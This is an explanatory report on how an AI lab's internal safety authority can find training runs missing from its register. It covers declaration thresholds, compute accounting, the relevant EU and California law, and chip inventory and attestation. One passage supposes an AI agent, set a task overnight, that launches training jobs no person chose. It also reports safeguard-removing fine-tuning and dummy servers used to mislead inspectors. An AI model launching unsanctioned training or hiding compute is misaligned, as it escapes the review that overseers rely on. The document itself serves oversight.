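# Detecting undeclared training runs on an AI lab's own compute clusters

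## What an undeclared training run is and how one can arise

An undeclared training run is one that an AI lab's own rules require staff to declare in advance, but that is missing from the lab's register of declared runs or listed there as something else. The problem of finding such runs arises wherever a lab has promised that a safety authority, a body inside the lab but independent of its research management, will review every significant training run. The authority works from the register, which gives each run's purpose, owner, starting model, data and planned compute, but it cannot tell from these entries whether a run is missing.

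### Clusters, jobs and training

Labs train their models on clusters, which consist of thousands of accelerators (processors built for AI work, such as NVIDIA's H100) housed in servers and connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. The operator (whoever runs the cluster and its software) divides it among many users through a scheduler, a program that queues requests for chips and assigns machines to them. Each unit of work the scheduler places is called a job. A job may occupy one server for ten minutes or tens of thousands of chips for days.

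Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training starts from random weights and adjusts them over a very large body of text until the model predicts text well. Post-training, which continues from an existing model, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means using a model without changing its weights, for instance to answer customers or generate data. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, which uses much of its chip time to generate attempts through inference.

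During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume. When a machine fails, engineers load the latest checkpoint and continue in a new job. A training run therefore usually consists of many jobs, each of which may look minor in the scheduler's log. Another team can also use a checkpoint months later to start a very different run.

An imaginary cluster of 100,000 H100 chips provides 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, where a chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, busy or idle. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89e14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format common in training. If jobs achieve 40% of that peak, a share known as utilisation, the whole cluster delivers about 1e26 FLOP in the month. A run of 1e24 FLOP would need about 700,000 chip-hours, which is roughly 1,000 chips, or 1% of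 the cluster, for the month.

### Why the register has to be complete

If a lab reviewed models only when it was about to release them, it would miss some of its strongest ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training.

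If responsibility starts in training, review must start there too, and that review depends entirely on teams declaring their runs. If a team trains a strong model without declaring it, the authority will not know the model exists, so it will not test the model for dangerous abilities, ask who can copy its weights, or set terms for its use inside the lab. The authority's reports on the declared runs may all be accurate and still mislead the lab's leadership.

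### Missing from the records, or recorded as something else

Some undeclared runs are easy to find. If the scheduler's log lists a large training job under its true name, someone can find that it is missing from the register by comparing the two in an afternoon. The harder cases take two forms, which require different checks.

A run may be missing from every record the authority can see. If such a run used 1,000 chips on the example cluster, recorded jobs and idle time would add up to 71.28 million chip-hours instead of 72 million, about 720,000 short. Compute accounting, which means showing that known uses add up to the cluster's whole capacity, is a natural way to detect this. It works only if the authority has counted the chips correctly and the idle time really was idle.

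A run may also be recorded under a false or misleading description, such as inference for customers, an evaluation, or a small experiment. The total then comes to exactly 72 million chip-hours, so the authority cannot detect the run by checking the total. It needs evidence of what the chips were doing, which can come from the chips' own readings, from power meters, or from the job's code, data and checkpoints.

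An authority could run one of these checks and wrongly draw a conclusion that only the other supports. A balanced account is good evidence that no jobs are missing, but almost no evidence about whether the jobs are labeled correctly.

### How runs go undeclared

Nobody has published figures on how often training runs are missing from labs' own registers, or why. But the way labs work suggests several causes, most of which don't involve anyone trying to hide a run.

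An undeclared run can arise through oversight. A team lead may assume that a colleague filed the entry, or a declared run may pause in March and resume in May from its last checkpoint, with a new owner, new data and twice the compute, while the register still shows the March plan. Undeclared runs can also start as side projects. Researchers often control an allocation of chips that they can use as they see fit, and a few may pool theirs to train a specialised model that appears on no roadmap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that training models that are never released is an ordinary part of research spending.

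Rules are harder to write for experiments that grow. Before committing to a large training run, labs do many smaller ones, called derisking runs, to test whether an idea works. One might be planned for 200 chips over three days. The results look good, so the team extends it for a week, then moves it to 2,000 chips, then keeps the resulting model because it is useful. It is now a significant training run, though nobody decided to start one. A rule that staff must declare such runs before they begin does not fit this case, because the run began as a small experiment.

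An undeclared run can also be fine-tuning that the people doing it consider too small to report. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists fine-tuning first among the gaps in laws that use training compute as their trigger, followed by methods that reuse an existing model, such as knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. Small runs can matter a great deal. OpenAI built its first reasoning models, the o-series that began with o1, by further training, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, assumed that this took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the base model, GPT-4o, which it estimated at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. At the bottom of both ranges, the further training comes to 1e23 FLOP, which on the example cluster is 70,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the cluster's chip-hours for the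 month. Reinforcement learning tends to run at lower utilisation, and at 10% instead of 40% the figure rises to about 280,000 chip-hours, which is still under 0.5%.

Staff can also disagree in good faith about what counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguity in how developers add up their compute creates loopholes. An honest team that resolves each ambiguity in its own favour may end up below the threshold for declaring a run.

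Some undeclared runs are hidden deliberately. A manager who expects a review to take three weeks before a launch has a motive to avoid it, and competition between labs strengthens that motive. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying work to stay outside a rule. The concealment may involve only part of the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish regular breakdowns of their compute for an outside auditor to verify. Its list of remaining risks includes both deception by executives and internal conspiracies unknown to the leadership. An internal safety authority is well placed to counter such a conspiracy because it has the leadership's support, but its position is much weaker if the executives themselves are hiding a run.

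The newest way an undeclared run can arise is through AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Suppose a researcher asks such an agent in the evening to raise a model's score on some test. The agent writes code, submits jobs and launches other agents, and by morning several training jobs have run that no person chose individually. The researcher can truthfully say they started no training run. Dean and Larsen's design for a compute log accounts for this by giving every research job a pointer to the agent that started it and to the workloads and agents it started in turn. Records of internal inference also point to any AI research jobs launched from it. Without these pointers, the log shows only whose account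 the agent was using.

These origins leave different traces. Someone who forgot to declare a run, or thought it too small to declare, had no reason to falsify the job's name or delete its checkpoints, so the job records are probably truthful and a careful reader can find the run in them. Someone who meant to hide a run may have made the records misleading, so an authority that has found only forgotten runs has not shown that it could find hidden ones.

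### How much of a lab's compute goes to experiments

Besides training its next model and serving its current one, a lab uses its cluster for a large amount of research, which complicates detection. The usual starting point for measuring this is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports of the company's finances, Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute, $2 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It then estimated, model by model, the cost of the final training runs, those that directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5. These made up about a tenth of the combined $5 billion for training and research. The spending figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

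Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, repeated the exercise when two Chinese developers disclosed their research compute on going public.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide. A single family of video models makes up much of MiniMax's figure, which drops to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not FLOP, and that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so experiments' share of FLOP is smaller than their share of spending. Spending is arguably the better guide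 for an authority that balances chip-hours, because an idle chip-hour costs as much as a busy one.

More recent figures are less detailed but consistent with these, and the sums are far larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. None of these figures separates final runs from experiments, so the 2024 and 2025 shares remain the best available.

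If the example cluster divided its chip-hours as OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, it would use about 19 million on inference, 5 million on final training runs and 48 million on everything else. An undeclared run of 1e24 FLOP, Epoch AI's low estimate for the released model GPT-4o mini, would take up 1.5% of that last category. It would be among thousands of legitimate experiments, many of which are also training runs.

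### Known clusters, hidden clusters and the view from inside

The fullest treatment of how to check compute use, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), examines how countries could verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It splits the task into two subgoals. The first is to check that declared (self-reported) uses of compute comply with the rules, which means checking that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses. For this, the verifier must account for the use of every known data centre and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

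Detecting undeclared runs on a lab's own clusters means accounting for how known data centres are used. It does not assess whether a declared run was safe, which is the job of the review itself. It also does not cover chips that the lab rents or owns without the authority's knowledge, so a clean result applies only to the clusters on the authority's list.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could serve these subgoals: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge the layers that rely on people to be the most readily available, and expect the technical ones to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially. They focus on uses of thousands of chips for several months, but a lab's authority will often care about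 smaller uses, such as the run on 1,000 chips for a month.

An authority inside the lab has access that makes up for some of this. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state has no reliable way of learning in detail what another computes, so a treaty inspector depends on the cooperation of the party under inspection. The internal authority can read the scheduler's log, the code and the cloud bills, enter the data hall, and ask the engineer named on a job what it was for. Even outsiders the lab invites get less access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had about 11 weeks, interviews with employees and internal data that Anthropic provided, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could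 publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic now plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The internal authority lacks separation from the people it checks. Treaty schemes assume sensors that both sides have vetted and trusted computers to analyse the readings, whereas a lab's authority typically starts with an account on the operator's own systems. The operator's software writes the job log, the operator's inventory records the number of chips, and the administrators who can edit both may report to the managers whose runs are in question.

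## Deciding which runs must be declared

An authority cannot search for undeclared runs until the lab has decided which runs staff must declare. Laws that single out powerful models mostly start from training compute, the number of FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the main reasons: more compute generally makes a model more capable, and a lab can estimate the figure before training and check it afterwards. It recommends using a compute threshold only to trigger further scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

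### Two ways to measure training compute

The hardware method starts from the machines. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), each chip's peak rate in FLOP per second (H) and the utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute of an example language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, it gets 6.5e23 FLOP.

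The parameter method starts from the model. It multiplies the number of parameters, or weights (P), by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, P includes only the active parameters.

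*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8e25 FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed count, which includes the extra arithmetic that long texts require, gives 4.06e25 FLOP, about 6% more. Both figures come from the model's architecture, so they show that the simple formula is a good shortcut for the detailed count, but not whether it agrees with the hardware method. Those two methods agree less closely, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both estimates exist.

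Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique, and does not force developers to reveal their architecture and data. Secrecy matters less to an authority inside the lab, which can look up the architecture anyway, but it matters a great deal that the method works with any technique. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play, used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 1e11 to train on the result. Someone who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The formula 6 × P × D likewise omits the compute a language model uses to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, unless someone adds it separately.

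The hardware method cannot separate the arithmetic of two programs that share a chip, and it misses any work that an outside provider did on its own machines. The peak rate also depends on the number format, and 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. When formats are mixed and can't be separated, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest one, which may overstate the total. They would also have developers report both estimates, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. An internal authority can ask about much smaller gaps because it can read the configuration files and talk to the engineer.

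### Thresholds on the example cluster

At 40% utilisation, the example cluster delivers 3.96e19 FLOP per second, so a run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for 29 days. Smaller runs would need proportionally less cluster time.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Share of the cluster for 29 days | Time on the whole cluster | Most runs that fit in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 70 million | All of it | 29 days | None |
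| 1e25 | 7 million | One tenth | 2.9 days | 7 |
| 1e24 | 700,000 | One hundredth | 7 hours | 75 |
| 1e23 | 70,000 | One thousandth | 42 minutes | About 750 |

The last column assumes that the lab divides its chip-hours as OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, which leaves 53 million chip-hours a month for training and research together. If staff had to declare every run above 1e24 FLOP, the authority would receive at most 75 declarations a month, which a small team could read. The actual number would be far lower, because no lab uses all of these chip-hours on runs just above the threshold.

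These conversions depend on utilisation and number format. At 20% utilisation, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes 1.4 million chip-hours. With 8-bit arithmetic and utilisation still at 40%, it takes about 350,000. A rule can state its threshold in both FLOP and chip-hours and apply whichever a run reaches first. Casper and colleagues propose something similar for laws, with separate triggers for compute and spending, so that one still works if a developer gets the other wrong or games it.

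### Why size alone misses important runs

Post-training can change a model a great deal with very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5e23 FLOP, which is 1% of its pre-training compute and about 250,000 chip-hours on the example cluster. Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama, went through a later training stage that taught it to favour the better of two answers. That stage took about 5e20 FLOP, or 350 chip-hours, which 100 chips supply in three and a half hours. The cluster's 53 million chip-hours a month could hold 150,000 runs of that size, so a size threshold low enough to catch them would produce more declarations than the authority could handle.

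The gains from such runs vary widely. The Tülu technique raised an average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2. But in another experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with additional compute equal to about 2% of its original training. That result dates from 2023 and comes from a small model on a single narrow test. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its larger R1 model on post-training and got disproportionately large improvements in reasoning, though Erben and colleagues caution that R1 is a single reference point. They also find that for specialised abilities, the choice of technique may matter more than the amount of compute, which is a serious problem for any rule based only on the amount.

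Small runs can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though less. This second finding is more relevant to a lab of honest researchers, because a team may weaken safeguards without knowing it and would see no reason to tell a safety authority.

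### Rules that catch small runs

One remedy is to count compute cumulatively, so that a model's total includes the compute used to train its starting model. Suppose a team takes a model trained with 9e24 FLOP, fine-tunes it with 5e23, then adds 8e23 of reinforcement learning. Neither step comes near 1e25, but the total is 1.03e25. This takes little paperwork if every checkpoint has a record of its parent and its running total, and false alarms are rare because the rule flags only models with large total compute.

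When compute is counted cumulatively, any run that starts from a model already over the threshold is over it too, however trivial the run. The lab must therefore decide how much added compute requires a new declaration, and a generous allowance would leave most of the important runs undeclared. If the allowance were one third of the starting model's training compute, a run starting from Llama 3.1 405B could use about 1.3e25 FLOP, or 8.9 million chip-hours, without being declared. Even DeepSeek's post-training of R1 would not have needed a declaration, since it took 20% of the budget, which is a quarter of the other 80%.

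A stricter rule requires staff to declare any training that starts from a frontier checkpoint, meaning a checkpoint of one of the lab's most capable models. It covers the 350 chip-hour run as well as the large ones. The rule should also cover distillation from a frontier model, since the new model may start from random weights and never load the frontier checkpoint.

The drawback of this rule is that many harmless runs must be declared. No lab has published how many runs such a rule would cover, but suppose the example cluster hosts 2,000 a month, of which 20 deserve attention. The rule would flag all of the other 1,980, a false-alarm rate of 100%. If every declaration led to a day's review, the authority would need about 100 reviewers. If each declaration took a researcher five minutes and was reviewed only when something else about the run stood out, the whole lab would spend about 170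 hours a month on declarations, roughly one full-time job.

The lab can also base triggers on a run's purpose. Staff would declare runs of any size that they expect to improve a model's abilities in hacking, biology or AI research, or to weaken its refusals. This produces fewer forms and false alarms than the checkpoint rule, but it depends on staff describing their intentions correctly and cannot catch unintended side effects.

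A lab can base the trigger on capability by testing each new model and requiring a declaration if its scores jump. Erben and colleagues suggest a version of this for regulators, who would investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Testing takes chips and staff time, and noisy tests raise false alarms. A larger drawback is that the results arrive after training, too late for a review that was supposed to precede it.

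These rules work best in combination. On the example cluster, a lab could require full review of any new model trained with more than 1e24 FLOP, and a five-minute entry for any training on a frontier checkpoint or its outputs. A run with a short entry would go to full review if its purpose were on the authority's list, if tests showed a jump, or if the model had received more than 1e23 FLOP of training since its last review. The 1e23 threshold is a judgement, though it matches the low end of Epoch AI's assumptions for OpenAI's first reasoning models. The authority should lower it if harmful runs are found below it.

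### What counts towards the total

Any compute threshold leaves room for argument about which work counts toward a model. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a project uses, including abandoned versions of the model, the generation of training data, and the training of any "teacher" model that the final model learned from. They point to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for it, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, whose outputs had helped improve V3.

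They allow two main exemptions. Developers need not count the compute others used to make free, open models and datasets, though regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months. Developers may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, if they justify the exclusion in an auditable, itemised report.

Erben and colleagues disagree on several of these points. They would count only computation that updates the final model's weights or produces inputs tailored to its current state. They would exclude abandoned experiments, which they regard as contributing to general knowledge. They also oppose a safety exemption, because safety techniques can also make models more capable. The Commission's guidelines fall between these positions.

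| Work | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Count, including discarded samples |
| Training a teacher model | Count | Leave out if the teacher stays fixed | Leave out |
| Safety work | Leave out if it adds no capability | Count if it updates the weights | Count training, leave out testing |

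The broad count suits an authority inside a lab better, because the authority has to account for every chip-hour anyway and an abandoned version leaves a checkpoint that someone can use later. If the safety exemption meant that safety training needed no entry, anyone could keep a run out of the register by calling it safety work. The lab can instead leave such work out of a model's total and still require an entry for it.

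Erben and colleagues also propose that developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. This is sensible for estimating total compute, where measurement error is about as large, but in a register of training runs it would exempt both Llama's fine-tuning and Tülu's preference training. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would let the enforcement authority demand an account of any technique it considers risky.

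### How the law treats fine-tuning

EU and Californian law both count a developer's fine-tuning of its own model toward that model's total training compute, but neither requires the developer to report each fine-tuning run. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass that threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider are part of one model's lifecycle. The provider must estimate the total compute before training starts and monitor it throughout that lifecycle. If it fine-tunes a model it has already reported to the Commission, it must keep the documentation and risk assessment current, but it does not have to report a new model.

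The guidelines' one-third test is easy to misapply. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the test never applies to the original provider. An earlier draft would have also applied it to the provider's own changes, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The threshold is high even for outside companies, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning falls below it.

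Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases, such as the research model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

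California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, not when a training run starts. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3e25 FLOP as a distinct covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. On the example cluster, 3e25 FLOP takes 21 million chip-hours, more than four times what the lab would use for all its final training runs in a month.

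A lab could therefore comply with both laws and still have no list of its post-training runs. If its safety authority wants one, the lab's own rules have to require it.

### What the run register should record

The register must contain enough information for someone who was not involved in a run to recalculate its size, trace its starting model and recognise its jobs. Erben and colleagues propose that developers keep documents for regulators that would include much of this information, such as the chips assigned to each phase, the expected utilisation, and the assumptions behind the compute estimate. An internal register must also link each entry to the scheduler and the checkpoints.

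| Field | What staff enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | Run number, owner, team, and the person or AI agent that starts the run |
| Purpose | Intended use, training method, and abilities the run should improve |
| Starting model | The exact checkpoint, the register number of the run that produced it, and its cumulative compute |
| Data | Sources, number of tokens, and the models that generated any synthetic data |
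| Planned hardware | Cluster, chip type and number, dates, number format, and expected utilisation |
| Planned compute | Active parameters, and separate estimates from the hardware and parameter methods |
| Jobs | A label that every job belonging to the run carries in the scheduler |
| Results | Actual chip-hours and FLOP, test scores, and the location of every checkpoint kept |
| History | Dated changes to the plan, and the authority's decisions |

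For large runs, the natural time to file is when the lab commits the chips, which Erben and colleagues place between a few days and two weeks before training begins. The entry then needs updating as the run changes. The Commission lets providers' estimates be off by up to 30%, and a lab could use the same margin and require an amendment whenever a run exceeds its planned chip-hours by more than that. For example, a team planning a derisking run on 200 chips for three days would enter 14,400 chip-hours. If the team extended the run, it would pass the margin within a day, well before it became a significant training run.

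Recording both compute estimates lets the authority check the declaration later. Suppose a team plans to fine-tune a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 billion tokens. The parameter method gives 6e22 FLOP, which at 40% utilisation should take about 42,000 chip-hours, or 512 chips for three and a half days. If the scheduler later shows 84,000 chip-hours, the chips may have run at 20% utilisation, or the team may have trained on twice as many tokens as it declared. The token count in the training log would help the authority tell which happened.

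## Counting the accelerators

An error in the number of chips affects everything the authority calculates later. The example cluster's 100,000 H100s sit in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If the authority misses 125 of those servers, or 1%, the uncounted chips could complete a run of 1e24 FLOP every month. Jobs on those servers would never appear as unexplained compute, because the authority's figure for the cluster's total capacity would not include them.

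### Four lists of the same machines

**Purchase and lease records** come from the finance department, so the people who run the cluster usually cannot edit them. Collecting them takes some work because there are many sellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes buyers getting chips directly from NVIDIA, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and from distributors and resellers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments collect several years of sales records from all these sellers. A safety authority can do the same on a small scale by asking each of the lab's suppliers to send it a statement of what they shipped. Because these records only add to the count, the authority must subtract whatever the lab has since sold, returned or scrapped.

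**The asset register** is the operator's own inventory, with a serial number, model, rack position and status for each machine. It is the most detailed of the four lists and the one the authority is testing.

**The management network** provides a list of machines that respond to queries. These servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that reports the machine's model, serial number and power state even when the main processors are off. The authority can query every address from its own computer, but it will miss any machine that someone has unplugged or connected to a different network.

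**The floor count** is what inspectors find when they walk through the building and read the labels.

The lists are useful as checks on each other only if they are independent. Many operators fill the asset register automatically from a scan of the management network, so the register and the scan will agree even when both miss the same machines. All four lists should also record the cluster at the same moment, or a server that is moved between one list and the next will look like a discrepancy.

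| Lists compared | Machine is only on the first list | Machine is only on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and register | Staff have not entered the delivery, or it went to another site | A partner or manufacturer lent it, or a sister company paid for it |
| Purchases and network | It is in storage, unplugged, or on another network | It is on loan, or finance filed the lease as a service |
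| Purchases and floor | The lab sold or returned it, or keeps it elsewhere | The hall also houses another company's machines |
| Register and network | It has failed, or its management port is disconnected | Installers connected it before anyone entered it |
| Register and floor | The entry is out of date or a duplicate | Nobody registered it, by mistake or on purpose |
| Network and floor | It is in a room the inspectors did not visit | It is unplugged, or on a network the authority cannot query |

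A mismatch between two lists rarely shows what happened, but checking a third often does. Suppose the invoices show 12,540 servers while the register and the network both show 12,500. If inspectors find 12,540 on the floor, the lab has 40 servers running, or able to run, outside the operator's records. If they find 12,500, the other 40 went somewhere else, and inspectors can start tracing them from the delivery addresses. Forty servers supply about 230,000 chip-hours a month, enough for a run of 3e23 FLOP. A rack's power draw gives a rough check on whether its machines are off.

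### Capacity outside the main cluster

Inventories of "the cluster" tend to omit machines that the main scheduler does not control. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for a lab with the example cluster, assuming eight H100s per machine.

| Category | Servers | Most chip-hours possible in a month | Evidence of actual availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares | 120 | 691,200 | Storeroom seals, stock movements |
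| Under repair | 60 | 345,600 | Repair tickets with dates out and back |
| Being installed | 200 | 1,152,000 | Date of first power-on, acceptance tests |
| Development machines | 90 | 518,400 | Local login and usage records |
| Retired | 150 | 864,000 | Disposal certificates listing serial numbers |
| Rented from cloud companies or partners | 250 | 1,440,000 | Contracts, invoices, providers' usage records |

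Together these could supply 5 million chip-hours, or seven runs of 1e24 FLOP. Most of that capacity will not be available, so the inventory needs dates as well as quantities. If the 200 new servers start work on day 21, they add 384,000 chip-hours to the month rather than 1.15 million. They may also run at high load for days before the scheduler controls them, because installers stress-test new machines. Development machines work all month but are easy to overlook, because engineers log in to them directly and no scheduler records the jobs. Retired machines often hold older chips with a lower peak rate, so the inventory should record chip-hours separately for each chip type.

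Repairs also change the serial numbers inside a server. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example cluster would need about 450 replacements a year, or 37 a month, so a few dozen changed serial numbers since last month's count are normal if repair tickets explain them. A cluster that runs its chips harder may well need more replacements.

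The authority usually cannot visit rented machines, so it needs a different way to count them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies audit the compute they supply to each customer, using allocation logs, billing records and usage data, and check that the customer's jobs add up to the chip-hours billed. Their proposal is meant for export control, but a lab can ask its own providers for the same figures and have them sent straight to the authority. Invoices alone are not enough, because cloud credits, a partner's donated hours and a team's trial account may cost the lab nothing and never reach its finance department. The authority should ask about every account held in the lab's name and count all the capacity the lab reserved, including any it did not use.

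### Proving that a chip is genuine

The simplest form of device identity is a serial number. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip as well as printing it on the outside, so an inspector can compare the two. The label alone is weak evidence. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men for conspiring to divert AI servers to China, alleging that they staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported that there were thousands of dummies and that, according to prosecutors, they later fooled a Commerce Department audit as well. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening machines by serial number, then requiring cryptographic proof of identity from a powered-on chip, a process called attestation.

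Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how attestation works on the example cluster's chips. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies. The check then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number of at least 128 bits.
2. The chip returns a report on its firmware and configuration that includes this number. It signs the report with a second key, which its permanent key has certified.
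3. The verifier follows the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
4. The verifier compares the reported firmware with NVIDIA's reference values.

A recording of an earlier answer fails the check because the number is new each time. A successful check shows that a genuine H100 with a particular identity is switched on and reachable, but not where the chip is or how many others the lab has.

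Attestation therefore exposes dummy servers, which make the count too high, because they cannot respond to a challenge, but it misses unregistered servers because nobody sends them one. Leaving those servers out makes the count too low, which is the more serious error for an authority looking for hidden runs.

The keys may not be perfectly safe. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. Shavit expects that someone with unlimited physical access could defeat attestation, but would usually leave damage an inspector could find. A research team inside a lab is a much weaker opponent than a state, so attestation is good evidence here, especially when an inspector is next to the server.

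On the H100, attestation is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the chip works on it. The mode needs a compatible host processor, and switching it on resets the chip, so the authority would normally test a server between jobs. Intel also runs a service that verifies H100 and B200 chips, which gives the authority a verifier outside NVIDIA.

### What is available for proving which chips form a cluster

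NVIDIA now offers hardware and software that cover parts of the problem. Its Fleet Intelligence service is free to owners of its data-centre chips. A small program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA, and the lab gets a dashboard showing its machines, their configuration and their health. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on demand. On H100s it works without attestation, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, so the example cluster would get only an unattested inventory.

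The Fleet Intelligence inventory covers only the machines that the operator has enrolled, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that staff assign each machine to a location by hand. The dashboard is therefore a well-maintained version of the operator's list rather than an independent count. It is still useful because NVIDIA keeps a copy outside the lab, for 365 days by default, and the authority can download the inventory and compare it with its own network scan. The authority should have its own login and ask about any machine that disappears from the list.

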